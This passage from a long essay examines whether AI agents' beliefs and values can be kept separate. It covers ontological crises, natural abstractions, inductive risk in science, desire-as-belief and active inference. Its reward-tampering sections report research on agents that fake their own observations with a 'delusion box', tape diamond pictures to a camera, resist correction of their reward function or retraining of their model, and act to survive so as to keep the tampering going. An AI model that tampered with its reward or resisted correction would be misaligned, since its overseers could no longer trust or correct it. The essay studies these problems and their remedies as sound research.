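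Improving the robot's model does not help, because the mismatch comes from the woman's model, which the designers cannot choose. Asking her for more guidance also has limits. Wentworth imagines an AI system that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the system learns that they prefer massacres to go unreported. The system could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people cannot foresee most of the effects, and some actions may not fit their model at all. For example, someone in a premodern society could hardly have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

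Many variables in an agent's model do match something in the world. Wentworth points out that trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others.

### Ontological crises

The same problem can arise in a single agent when it replaces its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model contains. For example, engineers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use that definition.

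De Blanc's remedy is to build a dictionary between the two models. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a dictionary that turns each new state into probabilities over old states, and another that goes the other way.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back.
3. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and for the sensor readings that each state produces.
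4. Adjust both dictionaries to make the total discrepancy as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The last column of the table applies de Blanc's dictionary to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

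| New cell | Old cell in the dictionary | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. The other goal becomes a preference for the fourth cell, with half credit for the third. This second result is a reasonable guess, but the agent's old values did not imply it.

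De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His search also settled on several different dictionaries, and he reports the best of ten runs. A more basic limitation is that the method compares only the two models' predictions and, by design, ignores the labels on the states. Suppose an old model has one state in which the missing friend is happy and another in which he is not, and both lead to the same observations forever. Swapping them changes no prediction, so the method cannot determine which new state should inherit the higher utility. It works best when the things the agent values affect what it will observe.

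Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes what might happen without a dictionary. In its example, an agent maximises the amount of diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer. An agent that could consider universes made of quarks, but found all of them equally good, would act in exactly the same way, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart by their behaviour. An observer of the husband who stopped caring about money had the same problem.

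Redefining a value for a new model can also require a new value judgement. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether the heavier carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that people cannot settle by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the diamond example creates its own difficulty by writing the goal directly in terms of a fixed model, which nobody would sensibly do. An agent that learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply when experience can determine what a term refers to, but it does not help with ghosts or carbon-14.

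Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, suggests requiring the dictionary from the start. The designer writes the utility function for a deliberately loose initial model, and the agent may consider only hypotheses that come with a translation into that model. The agent can then learn much without losing its values, but it can never revise the initial model.

### Values defined on observations

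De Blanc notes that a designer could avoid the problem by defining utility on the agent's sensor readings, because the list of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and its readings are only a proxy for that.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine what such an agent would do if it could control the proxy. They imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace what the environment sends with anything it likes. They consider four agents, all idealised learners modelled on AIXI:

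| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show the goal achieved | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | To predict its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | To rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids constant use of the box |

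The reinforcement learner compares the maximum reward of 1, which the box guarantees if it exists, with the average reward r it would earn without using the box. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box if it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower probabilities. If r is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%. The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because it cannot learn anything about the environment from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these conclusions with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

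The reinforcement learner is not mistaken about anything. It can still receive accurate information about the world alongside the false reward, and better beliefs only make it more confident that the box will work. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that under certain conditions the agent behaves as if its only goal were to survive, since this lets it keep the box running.

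### Values defined on modelled states

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides this kind of problem into two types. An agent may tamper with the program that computes its reward or with the information that program receives.

One way to keep an agent from tampering with its reward function is to have it judge every possible future by the function it has now. It then gains nothing from a rewritten function that gives high rewards for useless results. But if it expects its later self to follow a new function, it has a reason to stop its users from correcting the current one. The designers can remove that reason by making the agent plan as though its reward function will never change. Another remedy is to treat the intended reward as a latent variable that the agent learns about from its users. What it learns then depends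 heavily on its prior beliefs and its assumptions about how users give feedback. The designers must supply those assumptions because nobody ever observes the intended reward.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a small grid in which a robot earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The robot can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most by covering its view with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

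In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed solving this problem by rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. The robot knows it taped the pictures there, so they do not change its estimate of how many diamonds are in the goal area. It can earn more reward only by moving real ones. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the incentive to tamper, provided the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

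That condition ties the values to the model. Suppose an agent stores its beliefs about two states as a pair of numbers, and its reward is the first number. It is 90% confident of state 1, which it stores as (0.9, 0.1), so its reward is 0.9. After retraining, it is just as confident but stores the numbers in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). Its reward, which is still the first number, falls to 0.1, and it now has a reason to bring about state 2. The warehouse owners made the same mistake when they retrained the alarm without updating the cost file.

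An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, because its values give it a reason to resist learning. Everitt and colleagues again recommend that the agent plan as though its current model will stay in use. The agent then has no reason to interfere with retraining, but the engineers still have to update the reward function to match the new model.

The agent also has to be right about the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

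### When the model makes no prediction

An agent's values also depend on its model where the model makes no prediction, as when AIXI's beliefs leave some probability unassigned. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but loses half of the remaining probability each time. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on whether the designer treats the missing probability as death, ignorance or a defect.

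| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, when rewards can be as low as 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, when rewards can only be 1 or 2 | 4/3 |
| A defect, which the designer corrects by rescaling | 2 |

The second and third rows apply the maxmin rule to every way of filling the gap. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two rows agree whenever the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. In the third row, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, so action 2 becomes the better choice. The agent's decision can therefore depend on whether 0 is among the possible rewards, even if no action ever gives that reward.

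If all rewards are negative, an agent that interprets the gap as death may seek death to end its losses, as earlier work on AIXI found, while an agent that fills the gap with the worst possible rewards has no such reason to seek it. The death interpretation also lets the designer value a life cut short more highly than its worst possible continuation, a preference that the maxmin rule cannot represent.

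Planning for the worst has the technical advantage that, for a suitable class of utility functions, a program can compute ever closer lower bounds on a policy's value. This is not generally possible under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. They also know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match a real chance of death.

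The method also requires utility functions to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make little difference to total utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button on day t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t, the agent should press it eventually, but it always does better by waiting another day.

### Assigning value to propositions

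Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, traces several of these difficulties to the idea that utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. A utility function for friendship would then need a procedure for identifying friends in a description of quarks. Demski proposes to assign values directly to propositions, as in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. This lets "My friend is well" have a value even if the agent has no theory of what friends are made of. The agent only has to keep the values of its propositions consistent and update them as it learns, without ever evaluating a whole universe.

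He illustrates this with another button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete history, because after any number of days without a press, the press might still come. An agent that works with propositions needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 chance that it will never press the button, a 1/4 chance that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the chance of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can see that pressing now is worth 10, so it presses the button.

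In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that values should not depend on the current state of physics, but finds the proposal incomplete because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how observations change the propositions' values. She also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and argues that moving to propositions does not always make them manageable. For example, suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed.

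Demski replies that he combined several points for illustration, and that his opponents need not insist on computability. He also concedes that an agent of the kind he favours could put off pressing a button for ever while consistently believing that it will eventually press it. His proposal lets an agent state its values in its own vocabulary but does not explain how to translate them into anyone else's, and the robot at the graveside needs that translation.

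### Shared concepts

Translation would be much easier if different agents tended to form the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that they do, because the world itself favours certain summaries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can count on another to have its concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

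- It accounts for everything that the two sets of observations have in common.
- Alice can work it out from either set alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Alice can measure it in either of two distant parts of the gas, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one part from the details of the other. If her variable meets both conditions, Bob can compute it from any variables of his own that also account for everything the two sets of observations have in common. No weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob might use the complete first set as his latent variable, or the complete second set, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem's conclusion.

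Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. The theorem also does not cover some of the values that made the pointers problem hard. The missing friend's happiness, for example, fails the second condition because no available observation, let alone two separate sets of them, reveals whether he is happy.

Whether real systems form the same concepts is an empirical question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that the internal representations of more capable models resembled each other more. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons merely because they are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with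 those expected by chance, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models, including models of images and of text, still tend to agree on which items are most similar to a given item, but not on how far apart they are.

This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep the highest score. They show that correcting for this can remove the overall convergence, so they consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that some of the apparent agreement may reflect chance correlations.

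Even real agreement between models might come from shared data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current models learn from a world that people have photographed, measured and described at a human scale, so their similarity is weak evidence of what a very different learner would find. A shared human source helps in translating human values into today's models, but it is less reassuring for a system that later develops its own physics, as de Blanc's agent does.

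If two models agree about which things are neighbours, that may be enough to carry over a category from one to the other, such as which places count as forests. But utilities also depend on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Someone deciding which wood to save would need to know how far each one falls short of a healthy forest, and two models could disagree about that even if they agree on which woods resemble one most.

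## Are there arguments that beliefs and values cannot be separated at all?

The obstacles discussed so far come from particular machines, limited data, or observers who could see only an agent's choices. Some philosophers argue more generally that forming a belief already involves a judgement about what matters, or that wanting something is itself a kind of belief. If either claim is true, no engineer could fully separate an agent's beliefs from its values, however good the tools.

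### Inductive risk

No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

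The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The decision threshold makes Rudner's argument exact. If wrongly accepting that the drug is safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should accept only when the probability is above 0.999. For the buckles, if a wrong acceptance is only four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 0.8.

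The values here affect the threshold for accepting a hypothesis but not its probability, so this does not yet show that they affect beliefs. Rudner's argument is a problem for separating the two if describing the world requires accepting hypotheses. He thought it did, because he considered accepting and rejecting hypotheses part of a scientist's job.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show a 99.5% probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys, but too low for a doctor inoculating children. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can apply their own threshold, as the walkers did with the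 rain forecasts.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it does not resemble science as people know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal and argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 0.995 accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.995, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Critics say this leads to a regress, in which each probability needs another to support it.

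The regress is less serious than it looks. The fire alarm computes a probability of 0.03 and compares it with a threshold, without accepting any claim about its own probability. An agent that is unsure of a probability can average the possible values, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the scientist thinks that contamination rates of 0.2% and 0.8% are equally likely, her probability that this batch is contaminated is 0.5%, which is enough for the doctor to make a single decision about the batch.

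Rudner's rejoinder works better against a scientist who publishes her probability, because publishing is an action. She has to decide when to stop checking the number and how precisely to state it, and both decisions depend on what readers might do with it.

### Levi's cognitive values

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but argued that the errors involved do purely cognitive harm. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, describes the rule Levi proposed in 1967. An inquirer facing a question with k possible answers wants to avoid error but also wants an informative answer. A number b between 0 and 1, which Levi called the index of boldness, represents how much risk of error she will take for an informative answer. She rejects every answer with a probability below b/k and believes that the truth is among the rest.

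For example, suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Boldness b | Cutoff b/4 | Answers rejected | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | None | A, B, C or D |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | D | A, B or C |
| 1 | 0.25 | C and D | A or B |

The rule does not mention harm, so an inquirer can apply it in the same way to drugs and belt buckles. Its result still depends on a value, since her boldness, b, measures how much she wants information. The rule can also lead her to fully believe an answer that is probably false, as it does when three answers have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and b is 1.

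This matters because Levi's inquirer treats whatever she has accepted as certain in all her decisions, until she finds a reason to reconsider. Suppose she is asking whether a drug is toxic, and the probability that it is toxic is 0.02. With a boldness (b) of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25, so she believes that the drug is safe and ignores the 2% risk when she decides whether to sell it. To take the risk into account, she could lower b to 0.04 or less because of the possible harm, which is Rudner's point, or follow Jeffrey and make practical decisions from the original probabilities.

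### Choices made earlier in an inquiry

Even a scientist who only reports probabilities needs data, and Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values affect how scientists produce that data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results, and pathologists later examined the same slides of female rats' livers twice more. The table shows how many rats they judged to have liver tumours.

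| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

A pathologist for the US Environmental Protection Agency made the 1980 assessment. Seven pathologists made the 1990 assessment at the request of the paper industry and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 assessment.

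Many of the slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts borderline growths as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while one who ignores them puts the public at greater risk. The usual safeguard is to hide which rats received the chemical, so that errors fall equally on both groups. This could not fully work here because the slides from the two higher-dose groups, which had most of the borderline growths, also showed liver damage that pathologists could recognise.

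Scientists face a similar choice when they decide how large a difference between groups counts as a real effect. Suppose 10% of undosed rats develop tumours, and a chemical doubles this to 20%. With 50 rats in each group, a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level misses the effect about 60% of the time. A test at the 1% level gives fewer false alarms but misses the effect more than 80% of the time. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas says a two-year study with 200 rats costs about $3 million.

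Douglas argues that values should help scientists decide which errors to risk when the evidence leaves a choice open. She says scientists have to make these decisions themselves because policymakers never see most of the choices. But she does not think that wanting dioxin to be safe is evidence that it is.

A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to give each slide a probability, or to count the borderline slides separately, so that policymakers could apply their own standards. This would work for the liver slides, but only because somebody noticed the problem. A long inquiry involves too many small judgements for anyone to report them all.

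The same dispute arises in machine learning. In 2021 the philosopher Koray Karaca argued that designers of classifiers have to make social value judgements when they set the costs of different errors for training. Elkan's advice to train on unaltered data and apply the costs afterwards answers part of this argument, but it does not help if the labels already contain a value judgement. For rats on 10 nanograms of dioxin, a classifier calibrated to the 1980 labels would give an average tumour probability of 54% and one calibrated to the 1990 labels 18%, yet each would pass a calibration test against its own labels.

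### Climate models

Climate scientists usually report probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended, but Eric Winsberg and Justin Biddle argue that social values influence those probabilities anyway. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. Scientists estimate the probability of future changes from the spread of projections that today's models produce.
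2. That spread depends on choices that modellers made over decades, such as which physical process to add next.
3. The evidence often did not settle those choices, and social values did. For example, modellers gave priority to surface temperature and droughts because people care about them.
4. Nobody can work out how every choice affected the projections, so nobody can correct the probabilities for them.

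The last step is the important one. A doctor who knows how often a test gives false positives can allow for this when interpreting a result. To do the same, a climate scientist would need to know the effects of thousands of interacting choices, many made by other people. Making these choices also resembles decision-focused learning, since modellers with limited resources concentrate on the predictions that matter most to their users.

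Parker thinks the argument exaggerates the influence of social values. Modellers may add a process for other reasons, such as already having the code for it or understanding it better than the alternatives. She also argues that current knowledge does not justify exact probabilities, and that coarser estimates are less sensitive to the modellers' choices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for any probability of at least 66%. In 2007 it judged that warming was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average projection, which for an average of 3°C means 1.8°C to 4.8°C. A slightly different set of models would often lead to the same wording.

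However, coarse categories create a new threshold. A scientist whose estimates run from 60% to 70% has to choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not", and may reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

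Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that scientists could avoid such judgements by hedging. They could report a wider range, list several possibilities or state their assumptions, until what they say is as certain as "coal burns". Ward and Creel give the example of a vaccine that protects against infections with symptoms in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (2024). A cautious scientist could say that if infections without symptoms respond in the same way, the vaccine protects against those too.

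Ward and Creel object that findings hedged this heavily are often useless. A climate scientist who wanted to be virtually certain might have to say that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. Ward and Creel also report other critics' objections, including that scientists can be unsure even about what is possible, and that deciding which doubts are reasonable is itself a value judgement. In answer to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC's practice does not avoid the problem.

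Jeffrey's proposal therefore works better in some subjects than in others. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can follow it when their choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities, and when nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. It concludes that climate science does not meet these conditions. Rain forecasting comes much closer, because forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against the weather, whereas climate scientists have no comparable record of centuries with rapidly rising greenhouse gases.

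### Do stakes affect what people know?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and argue that the consequences of being wrong affect whether a person knows something. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. In a common example, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992, a woman wants to pay in a cheque on Friday but finds a long queue. She remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays.

Suppose a woman can queue to deposit a cheque now or come back on Saturday, when she thinks there is a 95% chance that the bank will be open. Queuing has a disutility of 1. If no bill is due, a wasted trip on Saturday has a disutility of 2, so waiting has an expected disutility of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and she should come back on Saturday. If she will miss a mortgage payment unless she deposits the cheque by Saturday, a wasted trip has a disutility of 1,000. Waiting then has an expected disutility of 50, so she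 should queue. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment, such as Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, hold that a person who knows something can rely on it when she acts. They conclude that the woman may know that the bank will be open when little is at stake but not when the mortgage is due, although her evidence is the same.

Moral encroachment is the similar claim that the risk of wronging someone can raise the standard for a justified belief. In an often discussed case, a woman at a Washington club took the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men at the club were staff, but defenders of moral encroachment say she needed more evidence than that because the mistake would demean him.

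The main objection is that knowledge and justification should depend on evidence, not on what is at stake. Otherwise, the woman at the bank could come to know its opening hours by learning that her mortgage payment was not due until next month. Critics say high stakes change what she should do, and perhaps how confident she feels, but not what she knows.

An engineer does not have to settle this dispute. In the bank example, the probability stays at 95%, and the stakes change only whether the person can treat her belief as certain. Encroachment is therefore a problem for an agent that uses one list of accepted facts for every decision. An agent that stores probabilities can avoid it, unless stakes also affect which probabilities are justified. In that case, a justified forecast might not be calibrated.

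### Desire as belief

David Hume held that beliefs and desires are distinct, and that no belief can motivate a person without a desire. Some of his opponents say that to want something is to believe it is good. If they are right, an agent's utility function is part of its beliefs, and evidence could correct it. In 1988 David Lewis proved that a simple version of their view conflicts with standard decision theory, and he returned to the result in 1996.

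The simple version says that for every proposition A there is another proposition, "A is good", such that

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is the value of A on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Jeffrey's later theory, it is the average value of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The thesis has to remain true as the agent learns.

Let A be "The town builds a dam". At first a resident thinks that A and "A is good" each have probability 1/2 and are independent. She then learns that at least one of them is true.

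| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The dam gets built and is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The dam gets built and is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The dam does not get built but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The dam does not get built and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the dam is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the thesis requires its value to rise to 2/3. But her evidence ruled out only a case in which the town does not build the dam. The two cases in which it does are still equally likely, so the probability that the dam is good, given that the town builds it, is still 1/2. V(A) is an average over those two cases, so it must stay at 1/2. The resident cannot satisfy both requirements, and Lewis showed that the same conflict arises for any agent whose beliefs are not trivially simple.

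Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit suggested in 2004 that "good" may work like "here", which refers to different places depending on who says it. On this view, "A is good" expresses different propositions depending on the agent's state of mind, so what it expresses can change when she learns something. After the news about the dam, it would have to express a proposition with probability 1/2. One candidate is true in all the cases where the town builds a good dam and in half the cases where it builds none, since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. This preserves the equation, but the resident's beliefs about what is good no longer have a fixed subject.

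Huw Price suggested a different repair in 1989, setting V(A) equal to the probability that A is good *given* A. In the example, this probability is 1/2 both before and after the news. The repair works, but it leaves little of the original thesis. If "good" means the same for every proposition, the new equation describes an ordinary agent that assigns a utility of 1 to good outcomes and 0 to the rest, and someone still has to specify which outcomes are good.

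A causal decision theorist can reject Lewis's calculation of value. In causal decision theory, if building the dam doesn't affect whether it would be good, the value of building it depends on the overall probability that it would be good. That probability rises to 2/3, as the thesis requires.

Lewis's result therefore supports the separation, at least against the simplest attempt to turn desires into beliefs, but it does not show that desires never depend on beliefs. If one of the ways to avoid the result works, an engineer could still store the resident's opinions about goodness in a separate file, but news about what the town had done could change its contents.

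### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, represents preferences as probabilities. An agent that prefers to be warm has a prior belief that it will observe warmth. It acts to make its observations match that belief, so designers do not need to give it a separate reward.

The agent compares actions by their expected free energy, and chooses the action with the lowest:

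G(a) = −Σₒ Q(o | a) · log P\*(o) − expected information gain

Q(o | a) is the probability of observation o if the agent takes action a, and P\*(o) is the probability that represents its preference for o. The first part is lower when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second part rewards actions that reveal more about the state of the world, so the formula also makes the agent explore.

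Suppose P\* assigns probability 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold, and the agent can observe the temperature perfectly. It can leave the heating off, use an unreliable heater or use a perfect one.

| Action | Chance of warmth | Preference part | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating off | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Use the unreliable heater | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Use the perfect heater | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

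The agent chooses the unreliable heater, even though it prefers warmth and nothing else is at stake. It does so because it values finding out whether the heater worked, and because its preferences are encoded as an expectation of being cold 10% of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the perfect heater, because it values information only if the information could improve a later decision. Designers can make the agent behave more like an expected-utility maximiser by making its preference for warmth more extreme. With P\* at 0.999 for warm, the agent chooses the perfect heater, because G is 0.001 for that heater and 0.88 for the unreliable one.

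Writing preferences as probabilities also makes it easier to confuse them with forecasts. Suppose the heating is off, so the chance of warmth is 0.3, and the agent has a thermometer that is right 80% of the time. If the thermometer indicates cold, the probability of warmth should fall to about 0.10. An agent that started from its preference of 0.9 instead of the forecast of 0.3 would conclude that the probability was 0.69. Designers usually avoid this wishful thinking by storing the preferences separately and using them only to compare plans.

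In 2020, Beren Millidge and colleagues compared active inference with control as inference, a reinforcement learning method that also treats choosing an action as an inference problem. They found that the main difference was where each method represents value. Active inference builds value into the agent's model of what it will observe. Control as inference adds a separate variable for how good an action is, so the model of the world can remain an unbiased description.

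Keeping values separate matters most when the agent learns. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn their preferences from experience, using the same mathematics that agents use to learn probabilities. Suppose an agent stores its preference as 9 counts for warm and 1 for cold, and each day adds one to the count that matches the temperature it observes. After 20 cold days the counts are 9 and 21, so its preference for warmth has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. This may be a reasonable account of how animals get used to a climate. But it would be a problem for an engineer who wanted the agent to fix the heating, because if the heater stayed broken for long enough, the agent would come to prefer the cold.

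Colin Klein argued in 2018 that prediction alone cannot explain motivation. An agent that only wants to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders answer that animals have prior beliefs that they will eat, move and explore, so the room would surprise them. This answer works by giving beliefs the role of desires. A hungry animal that "expects" food goes looking for it instead of revising the expectation, as a forecaster would revise a wrong forecast.

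### Which separation each argument threatens

Inductive risk mainly makes it hard to identify beliefs and values separately and to change one without changing the other. A reader who sees "9 of 50" in the dioxin study cannot tell whether the rats had few tumours or the pathologists were reluctant to count them. A regulator who wants to give more weight to public health cannot simply change a threshold, and may need someone to re-examine the slides. Rudner's own remedy was for scientists to state their value judgements openly and more clearly.

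Pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether an agent believes something depends partly on what is at stake, is a problem for specifying values and beliefs separately only if the agent stores accepted facts instead of probabilities. The desire-as-belief thesis, which treats desiring something as believing it is good, is a problem for every agent, because if it were true there would be no independent utility function to specify. Lewis's proof rules out the simple version of that thesis. Hájek and Pettit's version avoids this proof, but if it were true, an engineer could not change an agent's beliefs while keeping fixed what the agent means by "good".

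Active inference programs usually specify an agent's preferences separately from its beliefs. Whether one can be changed without changing the other depends on whether the agent also updates its preferences from what it observes.

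## Do language models hold beliefs and preferences that can be changed separately?

A large language model is a single neural network that does not store beliefs and preferences in separate files. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. An observer can ask it for a probability or a decision, but the same network produces both answers. Whether someone can change its beliefs and preferences separately therefore depends on how its answers relate to one another.

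Decisions alone are a poor guide to a language model's beliefs and preferences, as they are for people. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents choosing under uncertainty and tried to recover their beliefs and utilities. With realistic amounts of data, the choices were enough to estimate how closely an agent followed expected utility, but many combinations of beliefs and utilities fitted them about equally well. Adding gambles with stated probabilities identifies the utilities in principle, but it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%.

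One advantage of studying language models rather than people is that an experimenter can ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other, and can repeat both requests as often as necessary.

### Testing a stated belief

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this advantage to test whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decisions. They derive two conditions that must hold if it is, whatever the model's utility function.

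The condition called sufficiency holds when the decision adds no information about the truth beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 20 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the decisions must reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. The harms of a false diagnosis and a missed case cannot explain the difference, as long as each is the same for every patient.

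The other condition, monotonicity, requires decisions to shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Because the model can also defer, the test scores each action by how much better it is when the disease is present than when it is absent, and the average score must rise with the stated probability. Suppose clearing a patient scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If the model clears 70% of low-probability patients, defers on 20% and diagnoses 10%, the average is 0.2. If the figures for higher-probability patients are 40%, 40% and 20%, the average is 0.4, so the model passes. The analyst may use any scores that make the average rise, so the test does not require assumptions about how good or bad each outcome is.

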